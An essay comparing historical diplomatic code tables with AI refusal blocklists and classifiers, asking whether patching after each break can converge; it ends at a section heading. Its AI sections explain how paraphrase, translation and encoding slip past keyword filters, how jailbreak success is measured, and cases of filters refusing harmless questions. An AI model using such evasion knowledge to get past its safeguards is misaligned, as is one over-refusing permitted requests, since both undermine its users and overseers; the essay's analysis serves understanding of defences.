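# Nomenclators and refusal blocklists: can adding entries after each break ever converge?

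## What are a nomenclator and a refusal blocklist?

A nomenclator is a secret table for writing in code. Part of it is a cipher alphabet, which gives a number or sign for each letter. The rest lists names, words and syllables, each with its own number or sign. Nomenclators were the main way European diplomats kept their messages secret from about 1400 to about 1850. A refusal blocklist is a list of words, patterns or known attack prompts that an AI system refuses to act on.

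Nomenclators and refusal blocklists both tend to grow. *What Was Encoded in Historical Cipher Keys in the Early Modern Era?* (Megyesi, Tudor and colleagues, 2022) follows nomenclators from short lists of people and places to whole codebooks. Codebreakers went on reading the letters throughout those centuries. AI developers likewise extend their filters when someone finds a way past them. Whether a defender who adds an entry after every break can ever finish depends on what an entry does and what would count as finished.

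### A toy nomenclator

A cipher replaces letters, a code replaces words, and a nomenclator does both. The historian David Kahn called it "half a code and half a cipher", a description Klaus Pommerening of the University of Mainz quotes in his notes on codebooks. Its list of words at first held only names, hence the term. The earliest known user, Gabriele de Lavinde, worked for the antipope Clement VII in 1379.

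*Revisited: A terminology for codes and nomenclators*, a glossary by Klaus Schmeh (ScienceBlogs, 2018), provides a few more terms. A code group is the number or symbol that stands for an entry. Homophones are different code groups with the same meaning; a clerk uses them in turn so that no single number appears suspiciously often. A null is a code group with no meaning, meant to mislead. The invented table below has 15 entries, including a syllable (EN), two names and a null.

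| Entry | Code group | Entry | Code group | Entry | Code group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 47, 83 | N | 11 | EN | 23 |
| D | 62 | R | 68 | AND | 59 |
| E | 29, 55, 90 | S | 41 | TO | 14 |
| I | 74 | T | 87 | MILAN | 72 |
| M | 36 | (null) | 96 | VENICE | 35 |

An envoy wants to write: "Milan means to raid Venice at Easter. Send men and arms to Venice." MILAN becomes 72. MEANS is not in the list, so the clerk spells it out as 36 29 18 11 41. SEND takes only three groups, 41 23 62, because the table has a number for EN. The clerk drops in the null before EASTER and again before ARMS, and the courier carries this:

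72 36 29 18 11 41 14 68 47 74 62 35 83 87 96 55 18 41 87 90 68 41 23 62 36 23 59 96 47 68 36 41 14 35

A codebreaker who intercepts the message will start by counting how often each group appears. E is the most common letter in the envoy's sentence, making up 9 of its 52 letters. If every letter had only one number, E's number would be the most frequent, and the usual first guess, that the most frequent number stands for E, would be right. In the enciphered version, the most common group is 41, which appears four times and stands for S, followed by 36 and 68 with three appearances each. The groups for VENICE and EN cover six of the nine Es, and the other three are each enciphered with a different homophone, so E's three groups appear only once each.

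The table still leaks information. The pair 41 14 occurs twice, which gives the codebreaker a repeated fragment to work on. The group 18 follows both 29 and 55, and in a longer run of letters such coincidences reveal homophones, since two numbers that appear next to the same groups probably mean the same thing. Pommerening describes the work as rebuilding the code piece by piece from frequencies, repetitions, patterns and guessed or known stretches of text. Whatever the codebreaker recovers also applies to every other letter enciphered with the same table.

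Counting hardly helps with the names. The group 72 appears once, and "Naples" would fit there as well as "Milan". The groups 35, which means Venice, and 96, which means nothing, each appear twice, so counting can't distinguish them. A codebreaker who had worked out all nine letters and the small words would read that somebody means to raid somewhere at Easter, and would have to get the rest from context, other messages or a spy. Each name in the list is therefore a small extra problem, and the larger the list, the more intercepted text the whole solution needs. The mathematician Claude Shannon later called the theoretical minimum the unicity distance, which is the length of intercepted text beyond which only one key fits. It is about 28 letters for an ordinary cipher alphabet in English, and far more for a table with thousands of entries.

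The order of the code numbers determines how much one solved entry reveals about the others. In a one-part table the code numbers follow the alphabetical order of the entries, while in a two-part table their order is scrambled.

| Word | One-part table | Two-part table |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 301 | 417 |
| MINISTER | 302 | 086 |
| MONEY | 303 | 733 |

If a codebreaker knows that 301 is MILAN and 303 is MONEY in the one-part table, then 302 must be a word between them in the dictionary, which leaves few candidates. In the two-part table, knowing 417 and 733 doesn't help the codebreaker work out 086. But the receiving clerk needs a second list, sorted by number (086 MINISTER, 417 MILAN, 733 MONEY), because nobody can find 086 quickly in a list sorted by word. Pommerening traces the two-part table to Antoine Rossignol, the leading French cryptologist of the 17th century.

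Clerks also left room for new entries. In *What is the Code for the Code?*, Mikhalev, Kopal and colleagues propose a standard vocabulary that includes a term for code groups listed in a key without a meaning, to be filled in later. A chancery could then add a new ally or general without drawing up a new key. They also warn that scholars use "nomenclator" and "nomenclature" inconsistently, sometimes for the word list alone and sometimes for the entire key. Here, "nomenclator" means the entire key.

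### How an AI system refuses

A chatbot's model may decline a request, or a separate filter may block the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

The first comes from refusal training, in which developers show a model many requests together with the response they want. The recipe in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a research experiment, pairs 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals. It also pairs 4,500 ordinary prompts, and 200 that look harmful but are innocent, with normal answers. Without these harmless prompts, a model could do perfectly well in training by refusing everything. The training changes the model itself, and nobody can inspect the model to get a list of what it will refuse. The model also doesn't learn quite what developers intended. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models had also learned to react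 to the harmless wording that remains in harmful training prompts after the openly harmful words are removed. The innocent requests that the models refused were closer to this wording, in the models' internal representations, than the innocent ones they answered.

The second point of failure, the separate filter, comes in two kinds. One is the blocklist in the strict sense. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one to companies that build on its AI models. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that looks for exact matches and holds up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each. Microsoft's content-safety service also allows up to 10,000 terms, and a new entry usually takes effect within five minutes. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* explains that an entry can also be a pattern, so that one line covers several spellings of a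 word.

The other kind of filter is a classifier, a model trained to judge whether a request or an answer should go through, including ones it has never seen. Anthropic, for instance, trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a set of written rules. A classifier outputs a degree of confidence, and somebody has to choose the threshold for a refusal. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes low, medium and high settings for this threshold. The low setting blocks only content the classifier marks as harmful with high confidence, the medium setting also blocks content marked with medium confidence, and the high setting blocks even content marked with low confidence.

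AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank whose chatbot must not give investment advice. One of its sample questions is "Should I invest in gold?" Suppose the bank puts the phrase "invest in gold" on a blocklist and also runs a classifier for investment advice, which returns the scores below (invented for this example).

| Request | Blocklist entry "invest in gold" | Classifier score |
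|---|---|---|
| Should I invest in gold? | blocks | 0.96 |
| Would bullion be a sensible home for my savings? | lets through | 0.78 |
| How do you say "invest in gold" in French? | blocks | 0.15 |
| Why did the gold price rise last year? | lets through | 0.45 |

The list catches the exact wording but misses the paraphrase, which asks for the same advice without sharing a word with the entry. It also produces a false positive by blocking a harmless translation question. If the bank adds "bullion" to the list, customers can still ask about sovereigns or krugerrands. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier gets all four requests right. At 0.8 it would miss the paraphrase, and at 0.4 it would block the harmless question about last year's prices. In practice, the scores of good and bad requests overlap, so any threshold risks errors.

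Classifiers also have blind spots, so in general we can say only that a classifier might catch a paraphrase. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) compared its own filter with a keyword filter and a general-purpose classifier. It describes the keyword filter as vulnerable to paraphrase, translation and encoding because it doesn't take meaning into account. The classifier coped with unfamiliar formats but struggled when role-play or metaphor only hinted at the harmful intent.

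### Jailbreaks and how to count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the question about bullion is one of the weakest kinds. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters, cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless questions rose by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals matters as much as the drop in successful attacks, because a filter that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

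Any such rate also depends on which attacks were tested. An adaptive attacker studies the current defence and changes method to suit it, so a low rate against last year's attacks may be a poor predictor of the rate against next month's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, treat it as normal for attackers to develop new methods against defences that used to work.

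Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, where a single technique works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Definitions vary, so two claims that "no universal jailbreak" exists may mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. In their own eight-question tests, however, they use the term only for attacks that got useful answers to all eight, and call any that got more than five a "high-risk vulnerability". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still drafting a standard definition.

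### What counts as a blocklist

People often use "blocklist" loosely for any filter that refuses requests, including trained ones, and developers' own wording encourages this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries "blocked". A trained classifier, not a list, blocked them, and the company later narrowed it by rewriting its rules and retraining it.

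Whether adding entries to a blocklist can ever converge depends on this difference. An entry in a strict blocklist, much like an entry in a two-part nomenclator, affects only its own item. A developer who responds to a jailbreak by retraining a classifier also adds entries, as training examples, but retraining can change the verdict on requests that nobody ever wrote down. These include paraphrases of the attack and, unfortunately, innocent questions that resemble it. The developer has to measure how far the change reaches. A defence that relies on strict entries needs a separate one for every variation, and people can rephrase a request in more ways than any list of 10,000 lines can hold.

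### Three meanings of "converge"

Repeated patching could converge in three senses, and a defence may do so in one and fail in another.

In the strongest sense of convergence, breaks stop altogether after some last patch. Few developers promise this. In June 2026, after the US government had ordered restrictions on Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the company suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible for anyone.

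A weaker sense of convergence is that the rate of new breaks falls towards zero. This still allows an endless supply of breaks. If the first round of patching turns up one new break, the second an average of half a break, the third a third of a break, and so on, the rate falls towards zero but the total grows without limit, passing 5 after about 80 rounds. Checking whether the rate is falling also requires holding the attackers' effort steady, which is why Cunningham and colleagues count vulnerabilities per thousand test queries.

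The last sense is economic, meaning that a break comes to take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. Anthropic's statement describes roughly this aim for Fable 5, which was to make jailbreaks either narrow enough to unlock little or very expensive to produce. Nomenclators could succeed in this way too. If a codebreaker needs until June to read that Milan will raid Venice at Easter, the warning comes too late, though the next dispatch in the same table will take far less time to read. Filters have a similar limitation, because only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do the work, and anyone who later copies it from a public post needs almost no effort.

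## Did code tables grow because they were broken?

Code tables grew enormously between the 14th and the 18th century, but the growth was uneven, and surviving records link little of it to particular breaks. A court that learned or feared that an enemy could read its letters usually replaced its table. We often don't know whether the new table was also larger, and in Spain secretaries seem to have responded to interception by moving towards simpler tables.

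### From a dozen names to a thousand entries

According to Kahn, the keys that Gabriele de Lavinde compiled in 1379 had word lists of only a dozen or so words and names. A key from Mantua dated 1401 gave each vowel several signs and is the earliest known European key with homophones. Láng (2018), in *Real Life Cryptology*, dates the first keys with all the usual parts (a cipher alphabet, homophones for the vowels, a word list and nulls) to Venice in 1411, the papal court in 1412 and Florence in 1414.

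The form was therefore complete quite early, and later designers mostly added to it. Signs for double letters became common during the 15th century and signs for syllables by the 16th. In Láng's description, a mature table had about 100 signs for letters, up to ten nulls, about ten signs for letter pairs, 100 to 150 for syllables, and 300 or more for words. The total was a little over 500 entries, which still fitted on one large sheet or two smaller ones. By the reign of Louis XIV of France (1643–1715), word lists of 500 entries were not unusual.

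Láng's own material comes from Hungary between 1526 and 1711, a period of wars and uprisings that produced a lot of secret writing. He collected nearly 300 keys, which he estimates are about 80% of those that survive, and almost 1,600 enciphered letters. Most of the 16th-century keys list no more than ten or twelve names. By the early 18th century, the lists run to several hundred entries, and occasionally a thousand.

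The Hungarian keys fit a pattern of steady growth fairly well, but the Spanish ones don't. *Construcción, uso y descifrado de los lenguajes secretos en el siglo XVI* (Benavent Benavent, 2025) describes a key of 2,400 words that belonged to Rodrigo González de la Puebla, a diplomat of Ferdinand and Isabella, at the end of the 15th century. The table below compares it with Láng's examples and Lavinde's keys. Some rows count only names or words and others count every entry, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

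| Date | Key | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1379 | Lavinde's keys for the antipope's correspondents | a dozen or so words and names |
| Late 15th century | González de la Puebla, Spain | 2,400 words |
| 1531 | Sigismund Herberstein and Hieronym Łaski | 2 names |
| 1545 | Johann von Tarnow, Polish ambassador to Ferdinand I | 1 name |
| 1658 | Prince György Rákóczi II of Transylvania and his envoy Jónás Mednyánszky | 7 names and titles |
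| 1664–1668 | A key in the Viennese files on a Hungarian conspiracy | 1,300 entries |
| 1703–1711 | Prince Ferenc Rákóczi II and his envoy to Russia | nearly 500 entries |

The largest key in the table is also the second oldest. Even within Spain, the trend in complexity changed direction more than once. The 19th-century historian Bergenroth described the ciphers Spain used for about fifteen years after 1480 as "simple and primitive". But *Spanish Ciphers* (2018), on the blog Cryptiana, reconstructs several ciphers that Ferdinand used in letters to his father in the decade before 1480, and describes two of them as rather complex.

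The Transylvanian key of 1658 was also simpler than the one it replaced. Rákóczi and Mednyánszky had a good table, with three numbers for each letter and separate numbers for syllables, but they dropped it for a plain cipher alphabet with seven names attached. Láng has no explanation for the change. Large and small tables were also used at the same time, sometimes by people working for the same cause. The 1,300-entry key comes from the papers of a conspiracy in which many other members relied on simple alphabets that the Habsburg court could easily have broken.

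### What the surveys of surviving keys measured

Comparing individual keys can mislead, since anyone can pick a small early one and a large late one. Beáta Megyesi and a group of historians and linguists have tried to measure the change across many keys in DECODE, a database of historical ciphers and keys.

*Key Design in the Early Modern Era in Europe*, an earlier survey by Megyesi, Tudor and colleagues, examined 700 keys from the 15th to the 18th century. The researchers used a computer script to count the symbols in typed copies of the 17th- and 18th-century keys and work out which code groups stood for what. Few older keys existed in typed form, so they described 251 keys from the 15th and 16th centuries by hand. Of the keys they measured for length, 72% had more than 100 entries.

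The survey also contains evidence of tables with thousands of numbers, but in 19% of the keys some code groups had not yet been assigned a meaning, and one key had 2,500 of these blanks. The highest number in a table may therefore reflect how much room its maker left more than how many words anyone needed to hide.

The later survey, *What Was Encoded in Historical Cipher Keys in the Early Modern Era?*, is larger. Megyesi and colleagues started from 1,610 keys and kept the 1,384 that had a word list, from 26 archives in ten countries. They recorded by hand which of nine kinds of content each list contained, such as names, numbers, syllables and grammatical words. At least two people labelled each of the first few hundred keys, to agree on the rules, and one person labelled each of the rest. The labels show how varied the lists were, but not how many entries they had.

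The lists became more varied between the 15th and 18th centuries, but not steadily. About 20% of the 15th-century keys had entries for numbers such as "hundred" or "thousand", compared with more than half of the 18th-century keys, and almost every 18th-century list included syllables. In the 16th century, however, fewer than half of the keys had entries for grammatical words like "for" or "not", a smaller share than in the 15th century, and the keys also lacked ordinary nouns and verbs more often.

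This dip counts against the idea that breaks caused the growth. Codebreaking became a regular government profession in the 16th century, and Láng dates the official codebreaking offices in Venice and at the papal court to around 1540. If tables had grown mainly in response to breaks, we would expect them to have grown during that century, not shrunk.

But the sample is too uneven to settle this. The researchers took whatever keys the archives had, many of them from Austria, Hungary and Italy, and could sort them only by where they are kept today, not by who used them. The tiny keys of the 1530s and 1540s in Láng's collection come from Habsburg diplomacy. Many such keys in the Austrian archives could produce a dip even if tables elsewhere were growing.

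### What courts did after a break

Spain offers the best evidence of how a court reacted to an interception. According to Benavent Benavent, a serious drawback of very large keys was that secretaries needed a long time to compose a substitute once an enemy had intercepted one. Spanish keys gradually became simpler. Under Charles V, who ruled Spain from 1516 to 1556, the secretaries replaced the key immediately after an interception. The new key sometimes looked just like the old one because they kept the same signs and changed their meanings.

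A table of this kind was different but not larger, and the secretaries could produce it quickly because they weren't inventing new entries. When a Spanish secretary replaced a key, everything a codebreaker had learned about the old meanings became useless for future letters, though it still helped in reading any old letters that had been kept. A refusal blocklist changes in almost the opposite way, because all the old entries stay in force when developers add a jailbreak.

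The most famous replacement came from Charles's son, Philip II. On 24 May 1556, according to Quirantes Sierra's *Philip the Second´s Cifra General*, Philip wrote to his uncle Ferdinand that he had decided to change his father's ciphers because they were obsolete or compromised. Mollin, in a history of cryptography, calls the old ciphers "deeply compromised". There is some evidence that Philip had been using inherited ciphers until then. Cryptiana's *Two ciphers used in the first year of the reign* (2018) traces one of his early ciphers to November 1555, six months before the decision, and concludes that it probably dates from Charles's reign.

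Philip's new General Cipher, dated 8 November 1556, had a cipher alphabet with homophones, a list of two- and three-letter combinations, and a dictionary of common terms. Kahn considered it one of the finest systems of its time. The episode is good evidence that suspected breaks led to a new table, but Quirantes Sierra doesn't count the entries in the old ciphers or the new one, so we can't tell whether the new table was bigger.

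The new table didn't last long either. In February 1557, three months after it was introduced, the papal secretary Triphon Bencio broke a letter to a Spanish cardinal in Siena and reconstructed part of the table from it. Nothing in Quirantes Sierra's account suggests that Philip found out.

Besides changing the table, Philip changed who shared it. Mollin says he adopted an idea from Giovanni Soro, a cryptographer in Venice, and divided his ciphers into two sets. The king and all his ambassadors shared a general cipher, and an individual correspondent could also have a particular one. Benavent Benavent describes the same division under Charles V, so Philip may have inherited it. A codebreaker who solved a particular cipher could read only one line of correspondence, but solving the general cipher exposed everyone who held it. In a separate study of Margaret of Parma, Philip's governor in the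 Netherlands, Benavent found that she used six keys between 1562 and 1567, four general and two particular. The Spanish court was adding whole tables, which is different from adding lines to one.

Spain's next famous opponent was François Viète, a French lawyer and amateur mathematician who read Spanish letters for Henry IV of France. Láng summarises the secret memorandum in which Viète explained his method, which was to find the vowels by studying which signs occurred together in twos and threes. The memorandum also describes the Spanish tables he had broken. They usually had three or four signs for each letter, one or two for each syllable, special signs for double letters, and several series of signs for common words and names. Viète could still read the letters, though the extra signs slowed him down.

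Spain's reaction is less clear. Kahn repeats a story that when Philip learned the French could read his letters, he complained to the pope that they must be using black magic. If the story is true, Philip thought his ciphers could not be broken by ordinary means, so he would have seen little reason to enlarge a code table after each break.

One later Spanish cipher looks different from its predecessors in ways that could look like a response to Viète, but these differences don't show that it had more entries. It used code groups such as "b24" for single letters as well as for words and syllables. Historians used to date it to about 1600, after years of French codebreaking, but Cryptiana's *Earlier Specimen (1596) of Spanish Cipher Cp.57 Broken by François Viète* (2023) reports an example from 1596, and its author thinks that Viète broke this cipher as well. The example also has misleading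 spaces between the groups, perhaps added to confuse codebreakers.

Ciphers were sometimes replaced on suspicion alone. In September 1562 Nicholas Throckmorton, the English ambassador in France, lost his copy of a cipher key. He wrote to William Cecil, Elizabeth I's chief minister, that he did not think anyone had found it, but asked for a new cipher with the next dispatch. Tudor Times' *Codes & Ciphers* quotes the letter and adds that he later recovered the old key. Throckmorton was asking for a different table and had no reason to care whether it was longer.

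A new table doesn't prove that anyone suspected a leak. Charles V introduced an extra cipher while two others were in use, and both stayed in use after he dropped it. Cryptiana (2026) infers that neither had been compromised. It reports the historian Pich-Ponce's explanation that the emperor wanted to sound out Mary Tudor about marrying his son Philip, and needed to hide the plan even from his closest staff, who could read the other ciphers.

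### Other reasons for a longer list

Key makers did add entries out of fear of codebreakers, even when no particular break prompted them to. Láng points out that dates, numbers and greetings appear in almost every letter, which makes them easy for a codebreaker to guess. Few 16th-century Hungarian keys had code groups for the months, but by the early 18th century almost all of them did. In one key from Ferenc Rákóczi II's uprising against the Habsburgs (1703–1711), 887 stands for "Your humble and unworthy servant" and 888 for the name of the envoy who signed the letters.

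These entries are the closest parallel to patching in the Hungarian keys, because each one blocks a known line of attack. But the designers were responding to a method that codebreakers used all over Europe, so they didn't need to wait for someone to read a Hungarian letter first. Security is also hard to separate from convenience, since a clerk who writes 887 both deprives the codebreaker of a clue and avoids spelling out a whole phrase.

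Punctuation shows how uncertain these explanations are. Láng lists punctuation marks among the weak points that designers learned to cover. Megyesi and colleagues suggest that the marks appeared in keys because people were using more punctuation in their ordinary writing by the 17th and 18th centuries. Both explanations may be right, and we can't tell from the keys alone which mattered more.

Changes of language also made tables longer. A simple Latin alphabet needed 22 signs or fewer. As correspondents moved from Latin to Hungarian, German and French, designers gave separate signs to letters that Latin lacked, such as "ö" and "ü". Almost 30% of the keys in the earlier survey by Megyesi's group contain more than one language.

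Code tables also grew because there was more to write about. Retortillo Atienza (2019), in *Ambrosio Spínola*, describes steep growth during the 16th century in both enciphered letters and networks of informants, and under Charles V the use of ciphers spread to all the Spanish embassies. The word lists reflected what their users needed to discuss. One list that a prince of Transylvania shared with a Hungarian magnate includes "peace" and "mining towns". One of Rákóczi's keys has no entries for politicians or battlefields but has many French words for emotions. Láng has good reason to think that Rákóczi used it with his Polish ally and lover, Elżbieta Sieniawska.

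Larger tables also needed people who could use them. At the Italian courts, specialists designed and broke ciphers while ordinary scribes did the mechanical work of enciphering. Hungarian leaders often enciphered their own letters, and complained about it. "I was working all night on the claves," wrote one, using the Latin word for keys. A court with full-time cipher staff could manage a longer table than a prince who had to decipher his own letters. A few correspondents asked their friends to encipher only the parts that were really secret.

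Some code tables grew through imitation. Louis XIV's court sent tables to Rákóczi, its ally against the Habsburgs, and many of Rákóczi's envoys received keys built on the French pattern. The ciphers in his foreign correspondence thus caught up with Western Europe's within a few years, while his generals still wrote to each other in simple alphabets of squares and triangles. The same enemy could intercept both kinds of letter, so the difference had more to do with who had supplied the tables than with who was reading the letters.

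A break can prompt changes to a table only if the table's owner knows or suspects that it has happened, and cares. Láng was surprised at how rarely the correspondents he studied discussed replacing a key. Rákóczi's envoys in Constantinople wrote several dozen letters using a single table in 1706 alone, and three of the letters begin with similar combinations of numbers. They kept using the table for years, in several cities and with several partners. After the uprising failed and Rákóczi fled to Poland, he used it again because his correspondent still had a copy.

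The Hungarians were not entirely careless. Most of the intelligence work that Láng found was physical. Soldiers stopped couriers, seized keys and sometimes tortured the messenger, and a longer word list would not have protected against someone who had stolen it. One commander who captured a batch of enciphered letters in 1678 reported that he could learn nothing from them without a key. Rákóczi and a few of his associates did try to break ciphers, and sometimes succeeded, but they were exceptions.

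In *Cryptographic Practices within Jacobite Diplomatic Networks (1715–1745)*, Rocher examines the same question for the Jacobites, who supported the exiled Stuart claimants to the British throne. The Stuart papers at Windsor contain 318 cipher keys, and Rocher studied 57 from the years around the Jacobite risings and invasion attempts. He found no clear link between how elaborate a key was and how important its users were. Such a link would be expected if the Jacobites had matched each key's strength to the danger. James Stuart, the claimant himself, and his secretary had some highly elaborate keys, but equally complex ones appear in routine correspondence.

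Rocher suggests that practical matters decided the choice, such as which keys were available and how easy they were to use. Making and distributing a key took time, especially for a secret network spread across Europe. In at least three cases the Jacobites reused a key over a long period or shared it between several correspondents, and they designed nine of the 57 keys for two or more correspondents from the start. Other keys are so similar that their makers may have borrowed parts from older ones. Keys that consisted only of a numbered word list had many more entries than the rest, which Rocher takes as a sign that the Jacobites strengthened their encryption when they had more to hide or when it mattered more. This is a sensible reading, but 57 keys is a small sample, and people with more topics to write about would probably also make longer lists.

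### Why a longer table could be easier to break

Larger code tables were not consistently harder to break, so growth in size isn't good evidence of a response to codebreakers. Papal keys are a clear example. The earlier survey by Megyesi's group cites research on papal ciphers from the 16th to the 18th century. Most of the 16th-century ciphers with homophones mixed code groups of different lengths. In the 17th and 18th centuries, word lists of various sizes were standard, and all the code groups in a table had the same length. The uniform length made the tables easier to use but also easier to break.

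A codebreaker has to know where one code group ends and the next begins. Suppose a clerk writes the digits 361487 without gaps. If every group has two digits, the message can only be 36 14 87, and the codebreaker can start counting groups at once. If a group can have one, two or three digits, there are 24 ways to divide the same six digits, and more than 120,000 ways to divide a string of 20. Most of these divisions would be nonsense, but the codebreaker has to rule them out. The papal secretaries gave up the protection of mixed-length groups, presumably because their own clerks were also tired of working out where the groups ended.

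The papal keys aren't representative of Europe as a whole. In the survey of 700 keys, the great majority had code groups of varying length in every century, usually with shorter groups for letters and longer ones for words. But the survey also found other protections becoming less common as the word lists grew. The share of keys with nulls fell from 96% in the 15th century to 27% in the 18th. Cipher alphabets with a single sign for each letter also became more common in the 17th and 18th centuries. Megyesi and colleagues think the longer word lists may be the reason. If a clerk has code groups for most of the words he needs, he spells out less, and a weak alphabet may seem good enough.

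How a designer numbered the entries could matter more than how many there were. In *Wrong Design of Cipher Keys*, Antal and Mírka studied 126 keys from the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) in a Marburg collection. They set aside drafts and the simplest alphabets, which left 93. Of these, 66 used numbers in at least two parts of the table, such as letters and words. About three quarters of the 66 gave each part its own range of numbers. In one key, 1 to 11 are nulls, 12 to 90 are letters, 91 to 100 are letter pairs, and everything above 100 is a word.

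A codebreaker who notices these ranges can set the words aside and attack the letters as an ordinary cipher. If the designer then adds another 500 words, numbered from where the list stopped, the clerk will spell out somewhat fewer words, but the letters are almost as exposed as before. The French Great Cipher, by contrast, resisted codebreakers for about two centuries with only about 590 entries, a quarter as many as González de la Puebla's word list.

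Even a well-designed table depended on the clerk, because unused entries made the table longer without making the letter more secure. In *A Typology for Cipher Key Instructions in Early Modern Times*, Megyesi, Láng and colleagues found written instructions with 235 of 1,610 keys. The longer ones tell clerks to alternate among the homophones instead of always using the first, to scatter nulls throughout the text, and not to spell out words that have their own code groups. Designers probably kept repeating this advice because clerks weren't following it.

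## Why did larger tables keep failing, and what ended the cycle?

At the end of 1811, the French army in Spain adopted a cipher about nine times the size of its previous one. Within a year, George Scovell, a British officer on the Duke of Wellington's intelligence staff, could read most of it. Wellington commanded the British and their allies against Napoleon's armies in the Peninsular War (1808–1814). According to the Military Intelligence Museum's *George Scovell*, French commanders began with ciphers of about 50 numbers, designed for quick use. They moved to the 150-number Army of Portugal Code in the spring of 1811, and then to the Great Paris Cipher, which had about 1,400 numbers.

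Scovell solved the 150-number code in two days, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The larger table occupied him for most of 1812. Accounts of its size differ slightly. *Dispatch from Minister of War Henri Clarke to General Caffarelli* (Hansky, 2021) describes an old diplomatic code of about 1,200 entries that the French extended to 1,400 for the war in Spain. *Maligned master of Boney's cipher*, an Irish Times review of Mark Urban's book about Scovell, puts the extension at 250 numbers. The highest number quoted from the dispatches in Charles Oman's *The Scovell Ciphers* (1914) is 1391, for General Dorsenne, so 1,400 is about right.

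### How plain words gave the numbers away

Enciphering a whole dispatch took hours, so French commanders usually put only the sensitive parts into numbers. Scovell began with the words they left in plain French. In April 1812 Dorsenne, who commanded the Army of the North, wrote to a colleague, "You want information on the military and administrative situation of 1238." The number almost certainly meant the Army of the North. Marshal Marmont mentioned 1383 just before an order to go down "this river", and the context showed that 1383 was the Tagus. When King Joseph, Napoleon's brother, then told a general to "117.8.7" the valley of the 1383, the military situation suggested that the code meant "evacuate".

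Numbers of soldiers were just as revealing. Marshal Suchet wrote that a Spanish general could assemble "786 692 1102", and that he himself had only "135 692 1102" to oppose an English expedition. The repeated pair 692 1102 clearly meant "thousand men". A codebreaker could then compare other reports of troop strength and work out that 786 meant twelve and 135 meant seven.

Each solved number helped against every French army in Spain, because their commanders shared the table. Marmont also used 786 for "twelve" when he complained that he would be left with twelve thousand men, and the minister of war, Henri Clarke, used it the same way in a date in a letter from Paris. Hansky could check Clarke's letter against an original French table that survives in the military archives. That table confirms that 1383 meant the Tagus.

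Scovell also counted how often numbers appeared. Forces News' *Spies And Sabres*, which draws on Urban, reports that 210 was among the most frequent and that Scovell worked out it meant "et", the French for "and". The table had homophones for this word, and Marmont's clerk used two other numbers for it in a single sentence, but 210 was still common enough to attract attention.

The entries the French added for the Spanish war were also a weakness. According to the Irish Times, Scovell noticed that purely military words clustered above 1200. Six of the nine names Oman lists as examples, including Wellington (1300) and Marshal Soult (1280), have numbers between 1216 and 1391. As with the keys from the Thirty Years' War that gave words their own range, a codebreaker could tell from the number alone what kind of entry to expect. To avoid this, the French would have had to renumber the whole table.

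Wellington's letters show that the cipher was solved gradually. On 18 June 1812 he wrote that he could not entirely decipher the intercepted papers. A week later he reported having the key to King Joseph's cipher, but on 16 July he still couldn't read all of a new letter from Joseph to Marmont. Scovell had not yet identified the number for either Plasencia or Aranjuez, so Wellington thought the letter ordered a French general to Plasencia instead of Aranjuez. Wellington's account contradicts Forces News, which describes this letter as the point at which everything came together.

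A partial reading was still valuable. Forces News says Wellington learned from the letter roughly when Joseph would arrive with reinforcements, and he attacked Marmont at Salamanca on 22 July, before they came. Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking contributed to the campaign. The CIA's *Spying for Wellington*, a review of a book by the historian Davies, says he considers the break useful but less significant than some have claimed.

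By the end of the year Scovell had solved 900 numbers. He had little material to work with, since his file contains 52 dispatches, only about 40 of them wholly or partly in cipher. He never solved the remaining third of the table, which included people and places that the French hardly ever mentioned. Because the French rarely used those entries, they gave little protection. By September Wellington could follow nearly everything except passages about obscure places or distant generals.

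### Did the French suspect a break?

The Naval Historical Society of Australia says that the French sent out the larger table because they soon realised the British were reading the 150-number code. That would be a rare case of a table that grew because someone broke its predecessor. But the story is doubtful, because the French went on mixing plain words with numbers and kept the new table for about eighteen months. They changed it only after the battle of Vitoria in June 1813, when British troops seized King Joseph's coaches and found his copy inside. The Irish Times says the French realised after Vitoria that the British had broken their cipher, but losing the table was reason enough to replace it.

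The French may have suspected the first break and still trusted the second cipher too much. Forces News and the Irish Times blame overconfidence for the words left unenciphered in the dispatches. If they are right, the size of the table did some harm, because generals who thought it unbreakable used it less carefully.

Lehning (2020), in *Le déclin de l'art de chiffrer sous Napoléon*, suggests another cause. The French Revolution had abolished the *cabinet noir*, the royal office that opened and read other people's letters, and France lost the expertise its staff had passed down for generations. In Lehning's example, from Germany in September 1813, Napoleon's chief of staff, Marshal Berthier, sent a dispatch in more than one copy in case the enemy stopped a courier. A clerk enciphered almost all of one copy but only parts of another.

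Sending duplicates was a sensible precaution, but enciphering each one differently let an enemy who captured both work out the code by comparing them. The partly enciphered copy orders the recipient to move as soon as possible "167 138 169", which is probably "sur" (towards) spelled out letter by letter. The same copy has the words "vous vous" in plain French, where the other has 175 138 167 164 90 138 167. Since 138 is U and 167 is S, 175 must be VO, 164 must be V and 90 must be O. With a few more steps and a map of Germany, the enemy could identify the towns of Coburg and Jena.

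### Why the Great Cipher held for two centuries

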